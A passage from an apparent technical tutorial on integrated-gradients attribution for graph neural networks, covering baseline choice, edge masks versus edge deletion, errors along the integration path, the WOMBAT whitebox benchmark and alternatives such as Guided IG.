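The model must be in evaluation mode. If two runs of the function with different random seeds give different rankings, the rankings are still partly noise and 500 samples are not enough.

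Choosing `pool` means choosing a baseline. A pool of all training atoms gives a comparison with the average atom, while a pool of atoms from inactive molecules gives a comparison with the atoms in those molecules.

### Counterfactual baselines

A chemist often has a specific alternative in mind, such as the same molecule with a carbon in place of one nitrogen. That alternative can be the baseline. Only one atom's features differ in this example, so IG assigns the whole difference in output to that atom's row, and two runs of the model are enough to compute it. If several atoms differ, IG divides the difference among them.

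The alternative needs as much thought as any other baseline. WISP, the atom-swapping method in Ji's comparison, replaces an atom with each chemically valid element and averages the change in the prediction. One test molecule contained furan, an oxygen-containing ring that liver enzymes attack easily. The only valid swap for the oxygen was sulfur, which produces a ring that is also easy to attack. WISP gave the oxygen a negative score for clearance, the rate at which the liver removes the drug, although furan speeds it up. WISP's scores also don't add up to the prediction, because they have no common baseline. Building the molecules and checking their validity makes WISP slow.

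Zhuo and Ge search for the counterfactual automatically. Their method, IG², takes a reference input from another class and changes the original input in small steps, each of which brings its internal representation closer to the reference's. The final input is the baseline, and the steps replace the straight line as the integration path. They report better attributions than earlier methods on images, text questions and maps of defects on silicon wafers, but they list no graph datasets.

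The idea could suit graphs in one respect, because Zhuo and Ge compare representations in the network's second-to-last layer. In a graph-level model, that layer usually comes after the readout, where molecules of 20 and 25 atoms have vectors of the same length, so they could be compared without matching their atoms. But the search would change one-hot features to fractional values, and the baseline it finds might not resemble any molecule. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a baseline built like an adversarial example, a tiny change chosen to fool the network, can add artefacts to the attributions.

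### Making the baseline neutral

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that has a near-zero score and carries no signal. Matuszek and colleagues use an all-zero baseline because all 14 of their whitebox models are designed to predict "no pattern" for it, but a trained model may not give an all-zero input a near-zero score.

McCloskey and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, wanted their model to predict a neutral 0.5 for the baseline, a molecule with all-zero features. They found that they had to add the baseline to the training data to achieve this. Each batch of 99 examples held 33 real molecules, 33 copies of the baseline with the label 1, and 33 copies with the label 0. The contradictory labels pushed the prediction for the baseline to 0.5.

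This only works if you can retrain the model, and the explanation then applies to the new model. It also suited their encoding particularly well, because their baseline zeroed the features of both atoms and atom pairs. In PyG, the edge list remains when the features are zeroed, so every molecular structure has its own baseline. Training would have to include zero-feature graphs of many shapes, and it would teach the model to ignore structure whenever the features are absent.

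Requiring a neutral output isn't enough to determine the baseline. In the three-node example, the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (−1, 0.5, 0.5) both give an output of 0, but one ranks the target node first and the other ranks it last.

### Comparisons on images and graphs

Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on an image classifier, Inception V4. For 1,000 correctly classified images, they ranked the pixels by attribution, replaced the highest-ranked ones, and measured how fast the logit fell. Baselines from the training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that a baseline can score better when it removes information in the same way as the test.

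In another test, Sturmfels and colleagues removed a box around the centre of the attributions. All the baselines then performed about the same, and only slightly better than random noise. They did not name a best baseline. They also cautioned that images with replaced pixels lie outside the training data, so a drop in the logit may partly reflect how unusual the image is.

Simpson, Millar and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-based Integrated Gradients for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, compared baselines on graphs. They trained three-layer GCNs to classify nodes, set the features of the nodes that IG ranked as important to zero, and measured fidelity, the average fall in the prediction. Negative fidelity means the prediction became stronger. Their synthetic graphs contain a small pattern, a "house" or a circle, and connect either similar or dissimilar nodes. The Gaussian baseline is the input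 plus random noise.

| Synthetic graphs | Zero | Uniform noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, similar neighbours | −0.055 | 0.021 | 0.014 |
| House, dissimilar neighbours | −0.040 | 0.027 | 0.034 |
| Circle, similar neighbours | −0.038 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Circle, dissimilar neighbours | −0.177 | −0.061 | −0.025 |

The zero baseline also had negative fidelity on the real citation networks Cora, CiteSeer and PubMed. This is surprising because the test removes nodes by setting their features to zero, which should favour a zero baseline.

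The result is a reason to check a zero baseline, but it is weak evidence for using either kind of noise. Most differences are a few hundredths, and the tables have no error bars. A node counted as important only if its score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, passed 0.8. With Gaussian noise, none of the selected nodes were in the house or circle on any of the synthetic datasets. Removing them still lowered the prediction in three of the four cases, so the two measures give conflicting evidence about whether IG found the right nodes.

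Simpson and colleagues wrote the comparison to support their own method, which scored higher than all three baselines on the synthetic graphs. The method starts from a distant node in the same graph and adds up gradients along the shortest paths to the node it explains, using the features of the real nodes on the way. Because it then sums the scores from all these paths, the totals don't satisfy ordinary completeness.

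### Checking a baseline

A few runs of the model show most of what can go wrong with a baseline:

1. **Write down the comparison.** "Why does the model call this molecule toxic, compared with the same molecule with carbon here?" leads to a different baseline from "compared with an average molecule".
2. **Compute $F(x')$.** If it is close to $F(x)$, the scores have almost nothing to divide. Scores of 0 everywhere may then mean only that the baseline gets the same prediction.
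3. **Compute $F(x')$ for many graphs.** If it varies nearly as much as the predictions do, much of what distinguishes the graphs is structural, and feature scores will miss it.
4. **List the features that equal their baseline values.** They score 0 by construction, so a score of 0 is no evidence that the model ignores them.
5. **Repeat the attribution with another baseline that fits the question equally well.** Keep only the conclusions that hold for both. In the three-node example, the baselines (0, 0, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0) both rank the neighbours above the target, but only the former gives the target any credit.

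## Attributing a prediction to edges

Scores for node features can't show that a bond mattered. In the earlier comparison of propane and cyclopropane, the ring's extra bond raised the output by 0.6, but the feature scores assigned part of this increase to two carbon atoms and left the rest in the baseline.

Edge scores handle this case better. Each directed edge in that model adds 0.3 to the output, so IG gives every bond 0.3 for each direction. Both molecules have an output of 0.9 with all edges masked, so the 0.6 difference between their predictions is the score of the one extra bond.

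### How an edge gets a gradient

An edge is either in the graph or not, so its gradient comes from the edge mask described earlier, in which $m_e$ multiplies the message sent along edge $e$. IG moves all the mask values from 0 to 1 together while the node features keep their actual values. Each mask value changes by exactly 1, so its score is simply the average gradient:

$$\mathrm{IG}_e = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(m)}{\partial m_e}\bigg|_{m=(\alpha,\dots,\alpha)}\,d\alpha$$

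*A Graph Based Neural Network Approach to Immune Profiling* (2022) applies this formula to a model that predicts tumour stage from a graph of tissue tiles and then combines the edge scores into one score per tile.

In the three-node example, the sum at position $\alpha$ is $s = 0.5 + 2\alpha$, which reaches 1 at $\alpha = 0.25$. The gradient with respect to each mask value is 1 before that point and 0 after it, so each edge scores 0.25. The scores total 0.5 because the output is 1 with both edges and 0.5 with only the target's own term. Saliency gives both edges 0 because it uses only the gradient at the complete graph, which is 0.

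The scores depend on which edges vary along the integration path. GSNN, a graph-network package, has an `IGExplainer` that can vary a chosen subset and hold the other edges at 1. If only the first edge varies in the example, $s$ runs from 1.5 to 2.5 and the edge scores 0. The package's documentation warns that completeness no longer holds, which is true relative to a graph with no edges. The scores still sum to the change that the chosen edges make when all the others are present.

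### Half-present edges

All the attribution in the edge-only run comes from points on the integration path where each edge carries less than a quarter of its message. If this were a trained network, its training data would have contained no such graph. Simpson and colleagues point out that IG assumes continuous data, whereas edges are discrete.

Training on whole edges doesn't determine what a network does with fractional ones, and the scores depend on it. Consider two functions of two mask values:

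$$F = m_1m_2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad F = m_1^2m_2$$

The functions $m_1m_2$ and $m_1^2m_2$ agree on every real graph, since both equal 1 if the two edges are present and 0 otherwise. But IG gives the edges 0.5 each for $m_1m_2$, and 0.67 and 0.33 for $m_1^2m_2$. The squared form can easily occur in PyG because all layers share one mask. In a three-layer GNN, a signal can travel from atom a to atom b, back to a, and to b again, crossing the edge a→b twice and the edge b→a once.

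`ShapleyValueSampling` avoids fractional edges because it only switches edges on or off, and it would give 0.5 to each edge for both functions. It needs many more forward passes on a large graph, and some of the graphs it builds, such as a molecule with half its bonds missing, are as unlike the training data as graphs with fractional edges.

### Absent edges and bonds with two scores

PyG's mask covers only the edges in the edge list, so a pair of nodes with no edge between them gets no score. A molecule with 20 atoms and 21 bonds has 380 ordered pairs of atoms, but only 42 of them, two per bond, get a score. The drug-screening network described earlier could score unbonded pairs only because it had input features for every pair.

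This matters when a prediction depends on a missing connection. Propane's output is lower than cyclopropane's because no bond joins its end atoms, but none of propane's edge scores can show that. Adding the missing pair to the edge list with a mask value of 0 would give it a score of 0, because the value would equal its baseline. With a baseline of 1 for this pair, each direction would score −0.3, which correctly measures the effect of the missing bond. A user would have to build this mask by hand and use a layer that sums its messages without normalising them, since in a GCN layer the extra entries would change the degrees and therefore the prediction.

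Each bond in the graph appears twice in the edge list, once per direction, so it gets two scores, which can differ a lot. In a node-level task with a one-layer model, only edges into the target node can affect the output, so the reverse edge always scores 0. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) adds the two scores to get one score for the bond, which preserves completeness.

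### Masking a message or changing the graph

Deleting an edge changes the adjacency matrix, the table with a 1 for every pair of connected nodes. In a GCN layer, this also changes node degrees, which rescales the other messages at the affected nodes. PyG's mask leaves the degrees and those messages unchanged.

IG can follow either kind of change. In the structural version, the number between 0 and 1 is an edge weight that also counts towards the degrees. Take the earlier three-node graph with a GCN layer, let the second neighbour's feature be 0.2 instead of 1, and explain the target's new value:

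| What IG moves from 0 to 1 | Score of the edge from $x_1 = 1$ | Score of the edge from $x_2 = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mask on the message | 0.577 | 0.115 |
| Weight that also counts in the degrees | 0.473 | −0.113 |

The weaker neighbour's edge gets scores of opposite sign from masking and deletion, and both are correct because they measure different changes. The edge's message adds a little to the target, but the edge also raises the target's degree, which shrinks everything else the target receives. Masking removes only the message and lowers the value from 0.859 to 0.744. Deleting the edge also reduces the degree, and the value rises to 0.957.

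`CaptumExplainer` always applies the mask to the message. A user who passes the mask to a GCN layer as its edge weights gets the structural version instead. DGL's `EdgeWeightNorm` module can divide each weight by the square roots of the total weights at its two ends. This can make the IG scores sum to 0 whatever the edges contribute. If every weight in the graph equals $\alpha$, the divisor is also proportional to $\alpha$, so the normalised weights and the output are the same at every point on the path above 0. Self-loops with a constant weight prevent this.

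Di Mauro and colleagues prove that masking and deletion give the same output if every layer meets two conditions: adding a message of zero must not change the aggregate, and a message's coefficient must not depend on which other edges exist. They compared the two on untrained models, trying every possible set of removed edges on a small graph:

| Layer | How it combines messages | Largest difference in the logit |
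|---|---|---|
| GIN | plain sum | 0 |
| GraphSAGE | plain sum | 0 |
| GraphSAGE | mean | 0.410 |
| GCN | sum normalised by degree | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | sum weighted by attention | 0.715 |

With mean aggregation, masking a message differs from deleting it because the masked message still counts in the denominator. If two neighbours each send 1, the mean is 1. Masking one neighbour's message lowers the mean to 0.5, while deleting the neighbour leaves it at 1. Masking and deletion also differ in GATv2, a graph attention network, because the attention weights at each node sum to 1, so after a deletion the remaining neighbours share the whole weight.

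The difference also showed up in trained models. Di Mauro and colleagues trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 classifiers on up to nine datasets and ranked the edges by both versions of IG. They then removed up to half of the edges, starting with the top-ranked, by masking and by deletion, and measured how far the predicted class's logit fell. For GIN, the two removal methods gave results within 0.00001 of each other. For GCN and GATv2, 11 combinations of dataset and model were usable, and in nine of them each ranking caused the larger fall when edges were removed by the method it was built with. When whole bonds were ranked and removed instead of single directions, this held for all 11.

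A user who ranks edges with PyG's mask and then tests the ranking by deleting columns from the edge list may therefore underrate the ranking. The experiment doesn't show which version is better. A large fall in the logit shows that the output is sensitive to that removal, but deletion can produce chemically impossible molecules, and masking can produce internal values that never occurred in training. The evidence on attention is also limited, because all three usable GATv2 combinations used molecular datasets.

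### Scoring features and edges together

PyG's `node_and_edge` setting moves the features and the mask along one path. In the three-node example, each neighbour's feature and its edge's mask value both equal $\alpha$, so the message between them is $\alpha^2$ and

$$s = 0.5\alpha + 2\alpha^2$$

This reaches 1 at $\alpha \approx 0.593$. The target's feature has a gradient of 1 up to that point, so it scores $0.5 \times 0.593 \approx 0.297$. A neighbour's feature has a gradient equal to the mask value, $\alpha$, so its score is

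$$\int_0^{0.593} \alpha\,d\alpha \approx 0.176$$

The edge's mask value has a gradient equal to the neighbour's feature, which is also $\alpha$, so the edge scores 0.176 too.

| Run | Target's feature | Each neighbour's feature | Each edge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features only | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 1 |
| Edges only | – | – | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Features and edges | 0.297 | 0.176 | 0.176 | 1 |

The joint run splits each neighbour's contribution equally between its feature and its edge. The split is equal because the feature and the mask affect the output here only through their product and both start at 0, so it doesn't reflect the chemistry.

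The joint run also shifts credit towards the target. A neighbour's two scores sum to 0.352, down from 0.4, while the target's score rises from 0.2 to 0.297. The target's own term has no mask and grows in proportion to $\alpha$. The messages grow as $\alpha^2$, so they are still small early in the path and contribute less before the output stops rising. Ranking by feature scores alone puts the target first after a joint run and last after a features-only run.

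Matuszek and colleagues define IG for WOMBAT along a joint path, with node and edge features both starting at zero, but they evaluate only the node scores. Ignoring the edge scores leaves their credit out of the total, and the joint path still affects how the nodes rank, so the result is not equivalent to a run that varies only the node features. If the question is only about atoms, it is safer to keep the edge features at their actual values.

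### GraphMask's test of integrated gradients

Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov tested IG on edges in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020). They gave each edge a separate mask value in every layer and used 0 as the baseline. The paper is mainly about their own method, GraphMask, which trains a small network to identify the edges in each layer whose messages the model doesn't need. PyTorch Geometric implements GraphMask in `torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.graphmask_explainer`.

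GraphMask replaces a dropped message with a learned vector. Schlichtkrull and colleagues chose this over zeros because a GNN trained on nodes with many neighbours may become unstable when a node has few. An edge might then matter only because it keeps the number of messages normal, whatever its message contains. They warn that a zero baseline could harm IG for the same reason. In PyG's GCN layer, for example, a node with ten neighbours and nine masked messages keeps its full degree but receives an unusually small total.

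They compared the methods on a task where the correct explanation is known. Each graph was a star, with 6 to 12 outer nodes connected to a centre by coloured edges. Given two colours, a one-layer GNN had to predict whether the star had more edges of the first colour than of the second, and it learned to do this perfectly. The correct explanation is exactly the edges of those two colours. Precision is the percentage of selected edges that belong to the explanation, recall is the percentage of the explanation's edges that a method selects, and F1 combines the two.

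| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure search | 100.0 | 16.7 | 28.6 |
| GNNExplainer | 100.0 | 16.8 | 28.7 |
| GraphMask, fitted to each graph separately | 96.7 | 26.2 | 41.2 |
| Information bottleneck | 55.3 | 51.5 | 52.6 |
| Integrated gradients | 88.3 | 93.5 | 90.8 |
| GraphMask, trained on many graphs ("amortised") | 98.8 | 100.0 | 99.4 |

IG did far better than everything except amortised GraphMask. Erasure search looks for the largest set of edges that it can remove without changing the prediction. The model still predicts "more" when only one edge of the first colour is left, so the search discards the rest, although the model counted them all. IG avoids this error because it doesn't look for a minimal graph.

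IG's remaining errors came partly from turning scores into yes-or-no decisions. Schlichtkrull and colleagues selected edges whose rescaled absolute score passed a fixed threshold, but the scores varied greatly with the number of edges in the star. IG might have done better on a test of how it ranked the edges within each star. The task also avoids IG's harder problems, because the model had only one layer, and so no long paths, and had to handle stars of different sizes.

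In deeper models, Schlichtkrull and colleagues argue, IG systematically underrates information that has to cross many edges. At the halfway position of the path, a signal that crosses one edge arrives at half strength, but one that crosses three arrives at an eighth. Suppose two such signals both have a strength of 1 in the complete graph, and the output stops rising at 1, as in the three-node example. Then

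$$F = \min(\alpha + \alpha^3,\ 1)$$

which reaches 1 at $\alpha \approx 0.682$. The one-edge route scores 0.682. The three-edge route scores 0.318 in total, or 0.106 per edge, although either route alone would produce the full output. Without the cap, both routes would total 1, and only the division among three edges would make the long route's edges look weaker.

Schlichtkrull and colleagues found signs of this in a three-layer question-answering model with an accuracy of 59.0%. They dropped all the edges in one layer at a time and compared the loss of accuracy with each method's share of attribution:

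| Layer | Accuracy without its edges | IG's share | GraphMask's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 33.1% | 11.3% | 51.6% |
| Middle | 41.6% | 33.0% | 28.8% |
| Top | 52.0% | 55.7% | 19.6% |

IG ranks the layers in the reverse order of the damage caused by dropping them. This is a strong reason to doubt comparisons of edge scores between layers, but it doesn't prove the explanation about long paths. When several masks multiply one signal, they all have the same gradient at equal mask values, whichever layers they are in. Half-present edges would therefore lower the bottom layer's scores only if its edges matter mainly through long paths. Dropping a whole layer is also a drastic change that upsets the degree statistics, a problem GraphMask's learned vectors were meant to avoid.

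PyG's shared mask returns one score per edge for all layers combined, so users can't see this imbalance. An edge that matters mostly at the start of a long route can still rank too low.

### What edge gradients have in common with other explainers

In *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, He, Rafiey, Mishne and Wang examine a simpler score, the gradient with respect to an edge's weight in the full graph, and prove when it matches other methods. One of these is GNNExplainer, which uses gradient descent to learn a mask value between 0 and 1 for each edge, so that the masked graph keeps the model's prediction with as few edges as possible.

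| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| One linear layer, two classes | GNNExplainer's ideal mask keeps exactly the edges that contribute positively to the predicted class |
| Two classes, and an edge's gradient has the same sign at every weight from 0 to 1 | GNNExplainer's ideal value for that edge is 1 if the gradient is positive and 0 if it is negative |
| Linear GNN of any depth, with a separate weight for each edge in each layer | The edge's gradient equals occlusion, the change in output when the edge is removed |

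These results leave out GNNExplainer's penalties, which also push mask values towards 0 or 1. The result about occlusion depends on each layer having its own edge weights. Each route through the network crosses a layer once, so the output is linear in any single weight. When layers share a mask, as in PyG, even a linear model can multiply by the same edge's mask value twice. In the earlier example $m_1^2m_2$, the first edge has a gradient of 2, but removing it lowers the output by 1.

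He et al. extend the result to networks with ReLUs only on average, assuming that every ReLU is active independently and with the same probability. Xu et al. needed a similar assumption for their random-walk theorem, and it is no more realistic here.

He and colleagues first tested the theory on graphs of 2,000 nodes, of which 10 were red, 10 blue and the rest grey. A one-layer linear GNN predicted whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. Edge gradients correctly separated evidence for the prediction, evidence against it and irrelevant edges. GNNExplainer gave 0 to both the evidence against the prediction and the irrelevant edges. Its masks were almost identical to those from a crude rule that gives 1 to every edge with a positive gradient and 0 to the others, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means two sets of scores are proportional). Running GNNExplainer for the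 opposite class recovered the evidence against the prediction.

GNNExplainer matched the crude rule less closely, with a similarity of 0.85, in a four-layer network that predicted a node's distance from the nearest infected node. Gradients with separate weights for each layer stayed very close to occlusion, even though the network had ReLUs.

On real data, He et al. trained GCN, graph attention and GIN models with one to five layers on eight datasets. They lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counted how many gradients changed sign. Few did in node classification, but almost all did in graph classification. GNNExplainer's results often still resembled those of the crude rule, but the theorem's condition clearly doesn't hold for the graph classification models. Two of the five attention models for one text dataset also performed at chance level, so we can learn little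 about useful networks from explanations of their predictions.

The sign changes matter for anyone who uses `Saliency` on edges in a graph-level task such as toxicity prediction. The gradient in the complete molecule may be positive even if removing the bond would raise the output. IG includes gradients from the rest of the path, but it scales the mask values of all the edges together, so its sign may not match the effect of removing one bond either. A user can measure that effect by setting the mask to 0 in both directions of the bond and running the model again.

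## Errors picked up along the integration path

IG can score an input that has no effect on the prediction. It averages gradients from intermediate inputs, and a feature may matter there without mattering in the complete graph. For a small case, keep the three-node graph with $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, but let the model compute

$$F = \min\big(x_1(1 + x_2),\ 1\big)$$

When both features are either 0 or 1, $F$ equals $x_1$ regardless of $x_2$, so the second neighbour never changes the prediction. On the path from a zero baseline, however, $F = \alpha + \alpha^2$ until it reaches 1 at $\alpha \approx 0.618$. Up to that point the gradient for $x_2$ is $\alpha$, so the second neighbour scores 0.19 and the first scores 0.81. The scores sum to 1, as completeness requires, so the convergence delta does not reveal the error.

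### Large gradients where the output is flat

Early evidence of unwanted gradients along the path came from image models. In the original three-node model, every gradient is 0 once the output stops rising, so the flat stretch adds nothing to the scores. In a trained network, the output can also stay flat because large positive and negative contributions cancel, and IG still adds each contribution to the score of the input it came from.

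In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani and colleagues measured this on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They split each path at the point where the logit had completed 90% of its total change and computed IG separately for the two parts. By completeness, the scores from the late part sum to only 10% of the change. Their absolute values were nevertheless larger in total than those from the early part:

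| Model | Average position of the split | Size of late scores relative to early scores | Similarity of full IG to early scores | Similarity of full IG to late scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

For all three models, the complete IG result had a higher cosine similarity to the late scores than to the early ones. The gradients were smaller in the late part of the path, but that part was longer.

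Miglani and colleagues suggested keeping only the early part of the path, which they call Left IG. They compared the effects of deleting the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked pixels, and Left IG separated the two slightly better than full IG on every model. For Inception-v3, the gap was 0.284 with Left IG and 0.249 with full IG.

Cancelling contributions are not always errors, though. Take

$$F = \min(2x_1, 1) + 3(x_2 - x_3)$$

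with all three inputs at 1 and a zero baseline. The output stops rising halfway along the path, yet setting $x_2$ to 0 lowers $F$ by 3 and setting $x_3$ to 0 raises it by 3. IG's scores of 3 and −3 for these inputs are correct. Left IG stops at $\alpha = 0.45$ and reports 1.35 and −1.35. Nobody knew the correct scores for the photographs, so the experiment shows that flat stretches contribute a lot but can't show how much of the contribution is wrong.

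### Models with a known rule

Matuszek and colleagues used WOMBAT to remove that uncertainty for graphs. It contains 14 whitebox GNNs, whose weights they set by hand so that the decision rule is known. Each detects one motif, a small arrangement of atoms and bonds, in real molecules. Pattern 12, for example, is a carbon with one hydrogen, a double bond to an oxygen and a bond to some other atom. None of the motifs contains a ring, because ordinary message passing can't detect rings in general.

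Each layer works like a set of logical tests. The message from atom $i$ to atom $j$ is

$$m_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i^T W_{\text{from}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j^T W_{\text{to}}) \odot \mathrm{ReLU}(e_{ij}^T W_e)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the vectors position by position. A position is positive only if the sender, the receiver and the bond all pass their tests. The receiving atom adds up its messages, adds a bias $b$ and applies another ReLU:

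$$z_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(b + \sum_{i \in N(j)} m_{ij}\Big)$$

The bias makes it possible to count suitable neighbours. With a bias of −3, a position that receives a 1 from each one becomes positive only if there are at least four.

After the last layer, an atom completes the motif if all $d$ positions of its vector are positive. Let $p_v = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_{v,j})$ be the product of those positions for atom $v$. Every model comes with two readouts:

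$$r_1 = \max_v\, p_v \qquad\qquad r_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \prod_v \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_v)\Big)$$

Both are positive if at least one atom completes the motif. The first has no upper limit, while the second can't exceed 1 and was exactly 0 or 1 for every molecule in the validation.

For that validation, Matuszek and colleagues drew molecules from PubChem, a public database of chemical compounds. They tested each model on more than five million molecules without its motif, including hard cases that share at least half of the motif's structural features. The models produced no false positives or false negatives. There is less evidence that the models recognize the larger motifs, because few molecules contain them. The tests included 24 molecules with Pattern 3 and 34 with Pattern 5, compared with five million for some of the small motifs. There is also no formal proof that the models are correct.

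### How the explanations scored

The test of the explanations used up to 10,000 molecules with each motif and 10,000 without it. Matuszek and colleagues added up the absolute feature scores of each atom and checked whether the motif's atoms ranked above the others. Their measure, AUROC, is the share of pairs of one motif atom and one other atom in which the motif atom has the higher score, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gets 1, and equal scores for all atoms get 0.5. These are the averages over the 14 models:

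| Method | Readout $r_1$ | Readout $r_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.972 | 0.500 |
| Input × gradient | 0.971 | 0.500 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.971 | 0.999 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.987 | 0.989 |
| SubgraphX | 0.899 | 0.894 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.534 | 0.536 |
| PGExplainer | 0.536 | 0.536 |

Saliency and input × gradient fail under $r_2$ because of saturation at the input. If an atom completes the motif, its $p_v$ is at least 1, so $\mathrm{ReLU}(1 - p_v)$ is 0 and passes no gradient, and every atom scores 0. IG does best under $r_2$ because it also includes gradients from the part of the path where $p_v$ is below 1.

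Under $r_1$, IG has almost no advantage over the simpler gradient methods, because the maximum gives attribution to only one copy of a repeated motif. For Pattern 10, a carbon with one hydrogen and three other neighbours, this lowers the scores of all three methods to 0.870.

PGExplainer trains a small network to score an edge from the final vectors of the two atoms it connects. In WOMBAT, most of those vectors contain only zeros, including those of many motif atoms, so the network often can't distinguish relevant edges from irrelevant ones. SubgraphX searches for an important group of connected atoms and returns only which atoms belong to it, so its rankings are coarse.

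On molecules without the motif, a method passed if no atom had an outlying score. Matuszek and colleagues left SubgraphX out of this test. The other six methods passed, apart from one PGExplainer result out of 140,000 molecules. Passing is weak evidence that a method works well, since an explanation that gives 0 to every atom also passes.

IG's average of 0.999 under $r_2$ hides errors on three motifs, about four fifths of them on Pattern 4:

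| Motif | Molecules tested | Imperfect IG rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern 1 | 7,660 | 39 (0.5%) |
| Pattern 4 | 1,137 | 173 (15%) |
| Pattern 5 | 31 | 2 (6%) |
| The other 11 patterns | 90,201 | 0 |

### How an atom outside the motif gets a score

Pattern 4 contains a nitrogen bonded to three carbons, two in ethyl groups (CH₂–CH₃) and one in a chain leading to the rest of the motif. A positively charged nitrogen can bond to a fourth carbon. In the molecule that Matuszek and colleagues analysed, the fourth carbon is in a methyl group (CH₃) outside the motif. IG ranks this methyl carbon above two atoms in the motif.

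The model has separate units for nitrogens with three and with four carbon neighbours. The four-carbon unit has a bias of −3. At position $\alpha$ of the path, the features of the sender, the receiver and the bond all equal $\alpha$, so each carbon's message is $\alpha^3$ and the unit computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(4\alpha^3 - 3)$$

It stays at 0 until $\alpha^3$ exceeds 3/4, at $\alpha \approx 0.91$, then rises to about 0.76 at $\alpha = 0.98$ and 1 at the complete molecule.

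If the methyl's carbon feature has value $c$ and everything else stays at $\alpha$, the unit is $\mathrm{ReLU}(3\alpha^3 + c\alpha^2 - 3)$. Its derivative with respect to $c$, the methyl's gradient at this unit, is 0 while the unit is off and $\alpha^2$ once it is on. To reach the output, the gradient then passes through the unit that detects two ethyl groups next to such a nitrogen, and through two atoms further along the chain. The ethyl unit must detect two groups, so it also has a threshold, which is probably why the methyl's gradient at the output appears only at about $\alpha = 0.96$. It peaks near 0.98.

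Removing the methyl from the complete molecule doesn't change the prediction, because the three-carbon unit takes over. But when the methyl is partly present, the prediction falls to 0. Any activity in the four-carbon unit suppresses the three-carbon unit, and weak activity isn't enough to replace the suppressed signal. The methyl arguably deserves some credit, since it determines which unit the model uses, but it shouldn't outrank atoms that are necessary for the prediction.

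Some of the 173 imperfect rankings may also come from approximating the integral. Matuszek and colleagues used Captum's default settings, which evaluate the gradient at 50 points along the path, only six of them above 0.96. Using more steps would show how many of the errors remain, but it would not remove the methyl's gradient, which follows from the formula.

The Pattern 5 error is closer to the example at the start of this section. A carbon in a six-membered ring, outside the motif, scores higher than an NH₂ group inside it. When the rest of the molecule is complete, changing the ring carbon's value between 0 and 1 has no effect on the output. But the carbon does strengthen a signal that passes through all six layers of the network. Near the end of the path, where the output has not yet reached 1, strengthening this signal raises the output, so the carbon gets a positive gradient.

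### Two models with the same predictions

Matuszek and colleagues then used what they had learned to build a model that IG explains badly. The original Pattern 12 model has one layer. One unit checks that a carbon with one hydrogen has a double bond to an oxygen, another checks that it has a single bond to some other atom, and the readout requires both.

The rewritten model has six layers:

1. The first layer detects the relevant carbons and oxygens. It also has a unit that is active in every atom with at least one bond.
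2. Layers 2 to 5 pass the carbon and oxygen signals on, provided that a neighbouring atom has the extra unit active. In a real molecule, a neighbour always does.
3. The sixth layer checks for the double bond between the carbon and the oxygen.

The rewritten model's extra condition never changes a prediction for a real molecule. But at the partial feature values along the integration path, the strength of the signals depends on the surrounding atoms, so IG gives those atoms part of the score. Each layer brings in atoms one bond further away. IG ranked every motif atom above every other atom in all 9,999 molecules for the original model, but in only 7.6% of them for the rewritten one. The rewritten model's average AUROC was still 0.97, so most motif atoms ranked above most of the others.

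Implementation invariance doesn't rule this out, because the two models differ on the fractional inputs along the path. A trained GNN could contain similar redundant steps, since training on whole molecules doesn't penalise them.

Another model in the paper shows that IG's good results depend on WOMBAT's architecture. This model uses GINEConv, a standard PyG layer, to detect a fluorine together with a carbon–oxygen double bond. IG's average AUROC was 0.708, with no perfect ranking in 9,999 molecules, mostly for reasons other than path errors. The model represents oxygen as a vector of zeros, the same as the baseline, so IG gave oxygen a score of zero. The atom next to the fluorine also scored zero, because the model only needs that atom to be present to receive a message. Edge scores might have captured this atom's role.

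According to Matuszek and colleagues, WOMBAT shows that these errors can happen and how they arise, but not how often they happen in trained models. They hypothesize that errors may be larger in GNNs whose messages carry more information from irrelevant atoms. They also advise against using the benchmark as a leaderboard.

### Three ways to change the calculation

Researchers have proposed other paths and ways to weight the gradients. The table shows the results of three of these methods on the function from the start of the section, and on the same function without its upper limit, $F = x_1(1 + x_2)$. In the second function $x_2$ does matter, since setting it to 0 lowers the output from 2 to 1.

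| | With the limit: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Without the limit: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in $F$ when the feature is set to 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| IG | 0.81, 0.19 | 1.5, 0.5 |
| Guided IG | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Integrated Decision Gradients | 1.35, 0.35 | 3.17, 1.17 |
| IG² | 0.97, 0.03 | 1.82, 0.18 |

**Guided IG** comes from Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*. They found that gradients on irrelevant pixels tend to point the same way at different positions on the path, so they accumulate instead of cancelling. Their path avoids large gradients where it can:

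1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient of every feature that has not yet reached its final value.
2. Select the features with the smallest absolute gradients, for example the lowest 10%.
3. Move only those features towards their final values, and add each one's gradient times its movement to its score.
4. Repeat until all the features match the input.

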